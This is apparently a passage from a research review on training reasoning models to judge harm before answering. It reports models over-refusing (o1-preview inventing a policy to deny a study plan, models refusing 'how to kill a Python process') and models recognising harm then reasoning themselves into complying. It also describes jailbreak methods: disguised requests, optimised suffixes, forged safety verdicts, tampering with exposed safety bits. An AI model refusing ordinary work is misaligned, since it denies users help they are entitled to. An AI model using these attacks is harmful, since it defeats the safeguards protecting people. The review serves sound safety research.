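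A model that memorizes the rules can also recall them incorrectly. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 responses from o1-preview and found 91 (0.09%) in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, a user asked for a study plan to apply to a Chinese university. The model classed this as academic cheating in its reasoning and refused. The written reasoning made the mistake easy to identify.

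Even perfect recall would only help the model apply the policy it was given. Mowshowitz considers the method good at correcting mistakes within a fixed set of rules, but not a solution for a model with the wrong aims or for rules that omit something important.

### Adding one assessment to the trace

Deliberative alignment needs detailed policies and a model that already reasons well. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests a much simpler method on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. It found that, when asked directly, these models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models, yet they still complied with most of the harmful ones. The test used only 50 requests of each kind, but the result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found in chat models.

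In and colleagues first added a sentence to each prompt that told the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. This lowered the average ASR from 80.2% to 54.6% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 51.0% on the 8-billion-parameter one. A prompt alone was clearly not enough, so the researchers built the assessment into the training data. Each trace has three parts:

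- The model restates the problem, in a sentence taken from an existing DeepSeek-R1 trace.
- It assesses harm in one sentence, written by GPT-4o, that begins "I think this instruction is" and gives a reason.
- If the request is harmless, it works out a solution and answers. If the request is harmful, a fixed sentence ends the reasoning and the answer is left empty.

The traces don't refer to a policy. The paper describes a set of 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) counts 859 harmful and 100 harmless requests in the released data. The examples average 171 tokens, and fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on one graphics card.

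After training, the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests fell from 74.6–79.4% to 9.7–17.1% across four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average scores in mathematics and programming changed little. The largest fall was from 72.6% to 69.5%, on the 7-billion-parameter model. But the trained models answered only 47.2–88.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, and the smallest model answered the fewest. The original models had answered at least 98.4%.

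In and colleagues also trained the models on STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples of reasoning over written safety policies, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. R1-ACT had a lower average ASR than STAR-1 on all four models and answered more safe prompts on three of them. Most of its advantage came from WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where the largest model's ASR was 23.2%, against 43.6% with STAR-1. On direct StrongReject requests, the two had nearly equal ASRs. A model of this size may therefore gain little from reasoning over a policy, although a thousand short examples are a poor test of the full deliberative alignment method.

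### Did the assessment improve the judgment?

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. One version learned plain refusals with no assessment, which allows a direct comparison with refusal training. Each cell gives the result for the 7-billion-parameter model first, then the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average ASR (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) | Mathematics and programming (%) |
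|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 / 79.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 72.6 / 58.1 |
| Plain refusals | 3.3 / 2.1 | 54.8 / 65.2 | 55.8 / 54.1 |
| Harm assessment, harmful requests only | 4.1 / 7.8 | 22.4 / 25.2 | 69.8 / 58.7 |
| Harm assessment, with 100 harmless requests | 17.1 / 9.8 | 69.6 / 88.0 | 69.5 / 59.8 |

Plain refusal training stopped more harmful requests than the other methods. Models trained to assess harm using only harmful requests also answered fewer safe prompts than the refusal-trained models. They had never seen an assessment of "not harmful", so training did little to teach them to write one. Adding 100 harmless examples corrected much of this but also raised the attack success rate (ASR).

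The assessment did not improve the separation of harmful from harmless requests. Treating the harmful sets and XSTest as one test gives a d′, a measure of that separation, of about 2.0 for plain refusals and 1.5 for the complete method on the smaller model, and 2.4 and 2.5 on the larger. The assessment did preserve the ability to reason, which plain refusal training badly damaged on the smaller model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal training, because no version combined plain refusals with the 100 harmless examples.

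The complete 7-billion-parameter model still refused to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", labeling the instruction "potentially harmful" in its trace. It also made the opposite mistake, labeling a dangerous chemistry question harmless when the user presented it as educational. A written judgment can evidently depend on surface wording, much as a probe's output or a safety bit does.

R2D (Reasoning-to-Defend) trains a model to label the safety of its reasoning step by step, so it can change its verdict when a later step reveals harm that it missed in the request. But repeated checking can add many false alarms. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, R2D refused far more everyday requests than PreSafe did.

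### Judging a draft of the answer

An attacker can disguise a harmful request, but an answer useful to the attacker has to contain the harmful content. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this in a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model drafts an answer in its reasoning trace, then judges the draft. OpenAI also judged responses when training GPT-5, but in Answer-Then-Check the model writes out its judgment for each request.

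One of the paper's examples concerns counterfeit identity documents, which a user asks about on the grounds that the information helps law enforcement. The request passes through the model as follows:

1. The model opens a hidden section and summarises, in one to five sentences, the answer it would give. Here the summary is a plan for making and selling the documents.
2. Still in the hidden section, it checks the summary against the safety policies it learned in training. It finds that the plan breaks the policy on non-violent crimes and explains why.
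3. It closes the hidden section and writes the only part that the user sees, "Sorry, I cannot answer as it violates my output policy."

If the user asks how to get to the point in business meetings, the model goes through the same steps, finds nothing wrong with its plan and writes a full answer. Judging a summary saves computation because the model doesn't have to write a complete answer first.

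To teach this pattern, Cao and colleagues built a dataset of 80,426 examples, about 35,000 harmful and 45,000 harmless. Nearly two-thirds of the requests use jailbreak techniques, and more than half of those are harmless, so the model can't treat a jailbreak technique alone as evidence of harm. Ordinary models refuse to write harmful drafts, so an "uncensored" model wrote them. Other open models wrote the summaries and safety analyses, and the researchers removed any analysis whose reasoning contradicted its conclusion.

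A flat refusal could harm someone who asks about self-harm, so the dataset includes about 500 examples in which the model identifies the risk and then responds with support. In tests on such requests, AI judges preferred the trained Llama model's responses to plain refusals about 95% of the time.

### How much does the draft add?

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also built a version of deliberative alignment, in which the model judges the request without writing a draft, from the same 80,000 requests. Using the same requests makes the comparison between the two kinds of judgment unusually close. The refusal-trained model in the table learned from 262,000 examples in the WildJailbreak dataset, which also supplied most of the requests for the other two methods. All the figures are for Llama.

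| Version | ASR, automatically refined jailbreaks (%) | ASR, persuasive framing (%) | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9 | 35.1 | 93.6 |
| Refusal training | 55.3 | 24.0 | 94.8 |
| Judges the request | 15.3 | 4.5 | 97.2 |
| Judges a draft | 10.2 | 3.2 | 97.2 |
| Judges a draft, with reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 0.3 | 99.2 |

Judging the request brought most of the improvement over refusal training, and judging a draft added a little more. Neither made the model refuse more safe prompts. This is a better result than R1-ACT's, probably because more than half of the training examples were harmless, compared with a tenth of R1-ACT's.

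Some of the gap between the explicit methods and refusal training comes from the data. The attacks in both columns use techniques that also supplied extra training requests for the two explicit methods, but not for the refusal-trained model. To remove this advantage, the researchers trained Qwen on only the 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak. ASR, averaged over direct requests and seven jailbreaks, was then 24.5%, against 35.1% for refusal training and 10.5% for the full dataset. The draft and check helped even without the extra attacks, but the extra attacks accounted for more than half of the total gain. On template-based attacks, the refusal-trained model was much safer, with an ASR of 1.0% against 30.7%. The WildJailbreak responses also came mostly from GPT-3.5, so the two models learned from different answers as well as different formats.

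The size of the results also depends on the grader. Llama Guard 3 filtered the training data, supplied a reward in reinforcement learning and graded the responses in the table, which could favour the new method. Under a separate grader, the HarmBench classifier, the Llama model's average ASR over the same eight conditions still fell from 34.7% to 4.2%. STAIR's model, which had looked much weaker under Llama Guard, was close behind at 5.4%, though it answered only 64.0% of the safe XSTest prompts.

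Training the models to reason about harm slightly reduced their general ability. Llama's average over tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 59.8%, and Qwen's fell from 78.0% to 75.5%. Refusal training on WildJailbreak reduced these averages more, to 54.5% and 72.1%.

An attacker can mislead a model that relies on its own written check by including a forged one in the request. When the researchers added a favourable verdict to the automatically refined jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 10.2% to 21.7%, although it rose by less than two percentage points for three other kinds of request. They suggest rejecting any user message that contains the hidden section's special markers.

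### Reinforcing the draft, or skipping it

The fine-tuned model writes harmful material into its trace by design. Providers can hide that section, but anyone who gets access to it can read the draft. Cao and colleagues address this with reinforcement learning that also rewards a safe draft. For a harmful request, the reward is

r = 0.45 · s_draft + 0.45 · s_answer + 0.1 · f,

where s_draft and s_answer are 1 if Llama Guard considers the draft and the final answer safe, and f is 1 if the model follows the format. For a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, half of the safety reward goes to answering instead of refusing.

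On direct harmful requests, the safety score of the drafts rose from 0.62 to 0.99 out of 1, and ASR on the final answers fell almost to zero. But a draft that is already safe no longer exposes what the attacker wanted, so the check has little left to detect. The model presumably now makes much of its harm judgment while writing the draft, as implicitly as a refusal-trained model does. After reinforcement learning, Qwen also answered fewer harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks (88.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original model), even though it did better than before on XSTest.

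Writing a draft and a check takes time. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen's average response grew from 550 to 911 tokens and the running time from 58 to 77 seconds. On jailbreaks, the trained model was faster than the original because it refused briefly where the original wrote long harmful answers. An adaptive version is trained on 1,000 ordinary examples to answer everyday requests directly, which avoids most of the extra time. Its average attack success rate on Llama was 5.0%, compared with 3.7% for the standard version under the same four conditions. But this version has to decide whether a request needs checking before it starts writing, and that decision is again implicit.

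Teaching the format takes little data. After training on 500 examples, Qwen's average ASR on those four conditions was about 11%, compared with 6% after training on the full dataset and 26% after refusal training on WildJailbreak.

### Unsafe behaviour left over from the original model

A model that learns to write safety reasoning from a few hundred examples may pick up the pattern but keep its older habits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) investigated this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller chat models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as students. Each teacher received requests with the relevant safety policies and wrote reasoning traces and responses. The researchers fine-tuned every student on each teacher's filtered output, which gave 42 teacher-student pairs.

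Larger teachers wrote safer responses but didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers could make students less capable, and the most capable student lost about half its score on general tests when it learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

The researchers then had the student models respond eight times to each harmful request. In many cases where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The models could evidently respond safely but did so inconsistently. Their unsafe responses still tended to contain reasoning, so a reasoning trace did not guarantee a safe answer.

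To find out where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its base model, meaning the same chat model before it learned to reason about safety. Both models read the same request and response, and the researchers measured the cosine similarity of their hidden states at the last token:

S(r) = (h_student · h_base) / (‖h_student‖ ‖h_base‖).

The students' hidden states were more similar to the base model's for unsafe responses than for safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the students inherited the unsafe behaviour from the base model. This evidence is a correlation, however, and could also arise because fine-tuning taught the students to write policy reasoning and refusals. That training would be expected to change the hidden states for refusals most, whatever caused the failures.

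The measure is useful in either case. The proposed remedy generates eight responses and keeps the one with the lowest S(r). The table shows the average change in ASR compared with generating a single response, so −30% would mean a fall from, say, 20% to 14%.

| How the system picks one of eight responses | DAN (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5 | −0.3 | +2.6 |
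| Highest confidence in the wording | +46.2 | +75.5 | +87.2 |
| Least similar to the base model | −28.2 | −31.3 | −35.4 |

DAN is a third set of harmful requests. Choosing the most confident response, which often helps in mathematics, made the student models much less safe. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, choosing the least similar response still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so that stage had not removed the inconsistency. The method had almost no effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that the inconsistency may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason.

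The remedy lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, and it requires eight responses and a second model for every request. It may also favour refusals in general. Usefulness was tested with mathematics and knowledge questions, which are unlikely to reveal whether the system more often refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The remedy also added little protection against an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. Deliberative alignment alone lowered the success rate of such an attack from 68% to 18% on a student model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 88% to 68% on one with 1 billion. With the remedy, the rates were 18% and 66%.

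## Does the written reasoning decide whether the model refuses?

Training a model to reason about harm before it responds assumes that the reasoning affects whether it refuses. Alternatively, the outcome may already be determined when the model starts to reason, so the written reasoning doesn't change it.

Evidence on this question can support three claims, in increasing order of strength: that an observer can predict early whether the model will refuse, that the reasoning doesn't cause the outcome, and that the reasoning could not change it. Early prediction doesn't prove either of the stronger claims. For example, anyone can predict that a good student will get 17 × 23 right, even though the student still has to work it out.

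### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,000 were disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 were written by experts about threats to national security and public safety. They also used 2,885 benign prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four guard models judged it to be one.

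The researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether the final response would be a refusal from the hidden state of the first token in the reasoning trace, using an enlarged set of 6,750 benign prompts. On held-out prompts, its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88%. These ranges are for harmful and benign prompts taken separately, so distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones cannot explain the probe's accuracy. A second probe, trained only on the text of the first token, performed close to chance on three models and reached an AUROC of 0.60 on GPT-OSS-20B, which shows that the hidden state contained information that the token's text did not.

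Further probes showed that the signal was weak during most of the request and rose sharply near its end. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary chat models. Just before the response began, those models' hidden states grouped by whether the model refused.

Some of the probe's accuracy may come from detecting the type of prompt. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the benign prompts from OR-Bench but only 3.0% of those from CoCoNot, so a probe that could distinguish these two sources would predict many refusals from that alone. A classifier trained on the wording of the request would have been a stricter control than one trained on the first word of the trace.

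### Does the outcome settle early in the trace?

To find out what the rest of the trace contributes, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight traces per prompt. They cut every trace after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q),

averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. With one refusal in eight, q is 0.125 and the variance is 4 × 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.44, so even a single dissenting response raises it considerably. If every response were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875.

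The measured values were below 0.2 for all four models given only the first 20% of the trace, and they fell further as the prefix grew. The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the reasoning, and that the later text mostly completes what the opening began.

The measure is too narrow to support that conclusion. It compares responses from the same cut, but doesn't compare responses at 20% with responses at 100%. A trace that produced eight answers when cut early and eight refusals when complete would score zero at both points. The measure also doesn't compare different traces. If four of a prompt's traces always led to refusal and the other four always led to compliance, the continuation variance would again be zero, even though the choice of trace would have determined whether the model refused.

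A related experiment measured how the average outcome changed with the amount of reasoning. More reasoning tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often and the other models comply more often, on both harmful and benign prompts. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop had little effect.

### Turning the reasoning off

Ri and colleagues also sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and labelled the prompt by the majority outcome in each condition. The two labels matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. So for most prompts, the models didn't need written reasoning to reach their usual outcome.

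Reasoning changed whether the model refused on up to 30% of prompts, but no model improved on both harmful and benign prompts. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant with both kinds, and made GPT-OSS-20B less compliant with both. The effect can be much larger in other models, since the distilled DeepSeek models that Chen and colleagues tested were far safer with reasoning off.

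### When the text changes its stance

In some traces, a statement that the request is dangerous is followed by a reason to help, or the start of a plan to answer is followed by an objection. Ri and colleagues tested whether these turns matter, using four traces for each of 500 prompts. Three large commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral.

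Only 15% to 34% of the traces contained a switch between the two leanings. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it, sampled 100 final responses from each cut, and compared the refusal rates. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters of all switches happened when at least 95% of the sampled responses already had the same outcome.

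Of the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome toward the new stance, so the text sometimes affects the answer. The test could also miss moderate effects. With 100 responses on each side, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would not normally be significant.

GPT-OSS-20B switched stance less often than Qwen3-8B, but a larger share of its switches had a significant effect. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 switches per trace, of which 0.10, or about one in twelve, had a significant effect. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.32, of which 0.09, or more than a quarter, did. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which may have tied its reasoning more closely to its answers, although the two models differ in many other ways.

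### Comparing several traces for the same request

An earlier study found that the reasoning had more influence on refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, then five responses from each trace. A grader scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace had no influence, responses from the same trace should vary about as much as responses from different traces.

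| Model | Average standard deviation, all responses to a request | Average standard deviation, responses from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace causally influences refusal. However, part of the difference between the columns comes from small samples. If one of the 25 responses to a request complies fully and the others refuse, the standard deviation over all 25 is about 0.20. The standard deviation is 0.4 for the trace that produced the compliant response and 0 for the other four, so the average per trace is only 0.08, even if the compliance had nothing to do with the trace. Small samples can't explain the fall to almost zero on GPT-OSS-20B.

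The influence is clearer in individual requests. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm, two of its five reasoning traces always led to a full answer and the other three always led to a refusal.

The researchers then selected 32 requests per model where the trace appeared to determine whether the model refused, to find when the outcome settled. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. At each length, they had the model write the rest of the trace and a response ten times. The outcome often settled after a single sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but settled gradually for GPT-OSS-20B.

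Small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the distilled model complied. On a request about identity theft, its average compliance score was 0.00 when the opening described someone else asking the question and 0.98 when the opening treated the question as the model's own task. The same two sentences produced similar scores on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (0.13 and 1.00), possibly because both models learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1.

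These findings conflict less with those of Ri and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and both found that responses from a single trace usually agree. Ri and colleagues emphasise that the outcome seldom varies once the opening is fixed, and Yamaguchi and colleagues that a different trace can lead to a different outcome, but both can be true of the same model.

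The two papers seem to differ on how early GPT-OSS-20B settles on an outcome, probably largely because they used different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts, including many whose outcome never varied, while Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only those whose outcome depended on the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues also let the model finish its reasoning, whereas the continuation test took responses directly from the cut. The contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and the distilled Llama model is more likely to be a real difference between models, since the same method produced both results. It could come from training or size.

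### Where does the refusal signal drop?

Other researchers tracked refusal through the hidden states and found sudden drops, but in different places. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and answers to ordinary UltraChat requests, then applied it to every token of the request and the reasoning trace. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning to about the level of safer models, then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, in the fixed text that closes the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, from the Phi and Qwen3-Thinking families, had little or no cliff.

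The probe's score has the same ambiguity as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, because all the refusals in its training data followed harmful requests and all the answers followed harmless ones. A high score in the middle of a trace might show only that the model still represents the request as harmful, which need not lead to a refusal. The cliff therefore might not mean, as it appears to, that the model is on course to refuse throughout its reasoning and switches just before answering. That reading would contradict the idea that the outcome is usually settled at the start.

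Ri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing refused and answered prompts within the harmful set and within the benign set. They measured the distance between the average hidden states of the two groups, relative to the variation within each group. This distance was large at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. The same pattern appeared in five more models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in which Yin and colleagues found a cliff.

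The two patterns may be compatible. Midway through a trace, the model could represent a harmful request as harmful whether or not it goes on to refuse. That would produce a high score on the first team's probe and little separation on the second team's measure. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying both measures to the same traces.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the drop at the opposite end, at the first generated token. They compared distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using directions taken from attention heads linked to refusal in the chat models. While the models read a harmful request, the refusal signals in the two groups were partly aligned. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models and collapsed in the reasoning models. Two of the distilled models also appear in the refusal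 cliff study, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The teams were evidently tracking different signals, and this evidence alone doesn't show that either drop is the moment of decision.

Changing the trace is a better test of whether it affects refusal than reading the hidden states. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made the trace begin with a single safety-related word, the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. In these distilled models, both the opening and the length of the trace affect the outcome.

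Starting the trace with a full sentence about safety also raised over-refusal on XSTest, from 13.2% to 38.0% on the smaller model and from 5.2% to 22.4% on the larger. The sentence made the models more inclined to refuse in general, so it didn't necessarily improve their judgment.

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Some reasoning traces identify a request as harmful and then give reasons for answering it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this self-jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts to several reasoning models, used Llama Guard to find the unsafe responses, and had another language model check whether the trace explicitly identified the risk. Nearly 80% of Qwen3-32B's unsafe responses and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's followed a trace that identified the harm and then overrode that judgment.

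Mao and colleagues sorted these cases by the kind of argument in the trace. For every model, the argument in more than 55% of cases was that a warning or disclaimer was enough to make the answer acceptable. Another 37% to 41% relied on reinterpreting the request as benign, for example as educational. In the rest, the logic was confused, often because the prompt contained complicated conditions.

This shows that, at least in the written reasoning, failure to notice harm is not the main problem in these models. It does not show that the argument caused the unsafe answer, because the labels come from reading the traces, and Mao and colleagues didn't test whether the model would refuse with the argument removed. In the stance experiment, most of the switches examined had no measurable effect on the outcome, so some self-jailbreaks may be arguments for an answer that the model was going to give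 anyway.

Mao and colleagues rewrote the faulty reasoning and fine-tuned models on the result. Qwen3-32B's average attack success rate over five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%. But the training data also contained new, safe responses, so the improvement can't be attributed to better reasoning alone.

The answer can also contradict the verdict in the trace. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B in seven languages. Both models often reason in English even when the request is in another language. For AdvBench requests in Nepali, 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's outputs combined a safe trace with an unsafe answer, compared with none for requests in English.

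Zhang and colleagues tested whether poorer reasoning explained the weaker safety in other languages by replacing each reasoning trace with the one the model had written for the English version of the request. The average attack success rate across six languages barely changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% on Gemma4-12B. Differences in the content of the traces therefore explain little of the gap between languages. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning in general, because the original and replacement traces may have had much the same content.

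Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe safety reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined response. In four open models of 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, most reasoning traces for harmful WildJailbreak prompts contained little harmful content. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This correlation is consistent with a predetermined response, but it would also arise if the reasoning controlled the answer.

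Kim and Kumar also trained their own model, with 1.5 billion parameters, using separate rewards for its reasoning and its answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded reasoning that explored how to comply, up to a limit, and answers that were safe. The model learned to explore harmful possibilities in its reasoning and then refuse. Harmful reasoning therefore doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, and how closely the two agree depends partly on training.

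### Predictable, but not beyond influence

There is good evidence that refusal can be predicted early. In four models from different families, a probe can predict from the first token of the reasoning trace whether the model will refuse, although some of the probe's accuracy may come from recognising the type of prompt.

What a model writes in its reasoning can change whether it refuses, at least for some models. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), replacing only the reasoning trace turned 48% of refusals into compliance on a distilled Llama model. The experiment used only 100 requests, and the researchers produced the new traces by pushing the model towards compliance, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary reasoning has this effect. The model still refused the other 52% of requests, which suggests that something besides the text of the trace also influences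 refusal.

When Ri and colleagues turned off the written reasoning, most prompts kept their outcome, so the models usually don't need it to refuse or comply as they do. The reasoning does make the difference on a minority of prompts, mostly borderline or disguised ones. Comparing traces is less informative when every trace for a request ends in refusal, because the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed. As Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge, a model might decide during its reasoning and still reach the same outcome each time.

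This fits the mixed results of training models to state a harm assessment. Such training can change behaviour by changing how the reasoning trace begins, or by changing the hidden states that produce both the trace and the answer. A lower attack success rate doesn't show which change occurred, and either could occur without the model using the arguments it writes to decide whether to refuse.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

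Ri and colleagues ran their main experiments on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation. They also found the valley in the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, but did not report continuation or stance experiments for that model. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, appears in the self-jailbreak study only as a source of text to classify.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including much stronger ones, on 200 harmful prompts with reasoning on and off, and measured the share of prompts they did not comply with.

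| Model | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5 | 88.5 |

The differences are at most 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that the small overall effect of reasoning isn't confined to moderate-sized models. But these are totals, which would not change if reasoning turned ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals. Li and colleagues also tested only harmful prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning helped the larger models recognise harmless requests.

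Outside researchers can't easily determine whether the written reasoning decides refusals in the leading commercial models. The experiments that cut or replace a reasoning trace require access to the original, and Yang, Meier and colleagues note that proprietary models' traces are not available in unaltered form.

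## Do explicit judgments resist jailbreaks better?

Most experiments report a lower attack success rate (ASR) for a model with explicit judgments than for the same model without them. These results don't show that a separate verdict resists jailbreaks better than refusal training, because few of the attacks were designed to account for the verdict. There are good arguments on both sides of that question.

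### The case for a separate verdict

The first argument is that a verdict has its own training target, so it shouldn't depend on how well the model connects harm with refusal. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained weak classifiers on hidden states and concluded that models already separate malicious requests from normal ones in the early layers. Safety training links that classification to guesses about emotion in the middle layers, and then to words of refusal. According to the paper, a jailbreak disturbs the link between the early classification and negative emotion. A verdict that acts directly on the answer would bypass this chain. The best support comes from PreSafe, where adding a head with its own target greatly reduced the attack success rate on disguised requests.

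But this can work without a readable verdict. PreSafe discards its head before deployment, and HARC ties the harmfulness signal to the refusal signal without producing a verdict. The argument therefore supports training on harm directly, which is only one part of an explicit design. Such training also doesn't help against jailbreaks that hide the harm so well that the early signal is missing.

The other argument for explicit judgments is that a system can repeat them while the model writes. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a response. Li and Kim's system uses a classifier token to keep checking after that point. In nested scenarios, where the request looks innocent at first, their system recognised the attack after about 13 tokens on average when it required three malicious verdicts in a row.

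However, the generated check in *Any-Depth Alignment* can also renew a refusal-trained model's judgment of harm. This check works poorly on models with weak refusal training, where a probe did much better. An explicit verdict seems most useful when a model detects harm but seldom refuses.

### A single number can be easier to mislead

When a decision depends on a single verdict, an attacker may need to change only that verdict, and Li and Kim's results show that a small change can be enough. Their system treats content as malicious when the estimated probability that it is benign falls below a threshold. This probability was usually close to 0 for direct harmful requests but around 0.5 for nested scenarios. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the ASR on nested scenarios from 6% to 14%. At a threshold of 0.1, the ASR was 66%, and the system took an average of 221 tokens to recognise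 the attack. An attacker can't normally change the threshold, but wording that slightly raised the estimated probability would have a similar effect.

The usual reply is that the verdict adds to the model's own refusals, so an attack has to get past both:

P(success) = P(verdict misses) × P(model complies | verdict misses).

If the verdict misses 20% of attacks and the model complies with half of those, 10% succeed. The model's own refusals matter for Feng and colleagues' safety bit, since their model still refused many unsafe prompts with the bit fixed at "safe". But refusal adds little protection if the same attack defeats both it and the verdict. Requests disguised as code defeated both of the internal signals that HARC measures. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that their red flag token makes such shared failures less common when a provider combines it with a separate classifier.

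Refusal training can also have a single weak point. Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a model's hidden states can disable many of its refusals, so spreading the judgment through the weights doesn't necessarily make it hard to disable.

### Training gaps and access to the weights

A classifier can also miss harm that doesn't resemble its training data. Feng and colleagues give this explanation for the safety bit's worst result, which was on AdversarialQA questions with an added suffix.

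Refusal training can also fail against attacks unlike those in its training data. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters with a version given further safety training by reinforcement learning. Attacks that a computer optimises token by token succeeded for 36% of harmful requests on the original model and 67% on the safety-trained version. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language and nothing like the optimised strings. A separate classifier at least has the practical advantage that developers can retrain it on a new kind of attack without retraining the whole model.

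Explicit judgments are more seriously limited when users have access to the weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can ignore a red flag or fix a safety bit at 1. Feng and colleagues accept this risk for research but say a deployed system would need access controls on the bit. Xhonneux and colleagues exclude such attackers from their claims.

Ordinary refusals also fail under this kind of access, since even a little harmless fine-tuning can remove most of them. Finding a refusal direction or fine-tuning the model isn't very difficult, but changing one exposed variable takes less work. PreSafe doesn't expose a variable that can be changed this way.

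A company that keeps its weights private prevents direct tampering, but attackers can still develop attacks on open models. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on one open model and used them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of harmful requests. Further optimisation on the first model then did little to raise that rate.

### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

A fixed attack is one the attacker prepares without regard to the defence, such as a published set of jailbreak prompts. An adapted attack takes the defence into account. Attackers can adapt by reading the model's replies and trying again, or by targeting the mechanism that produces the verdict. Attacks on that mechanism test an explicit design much more severely.

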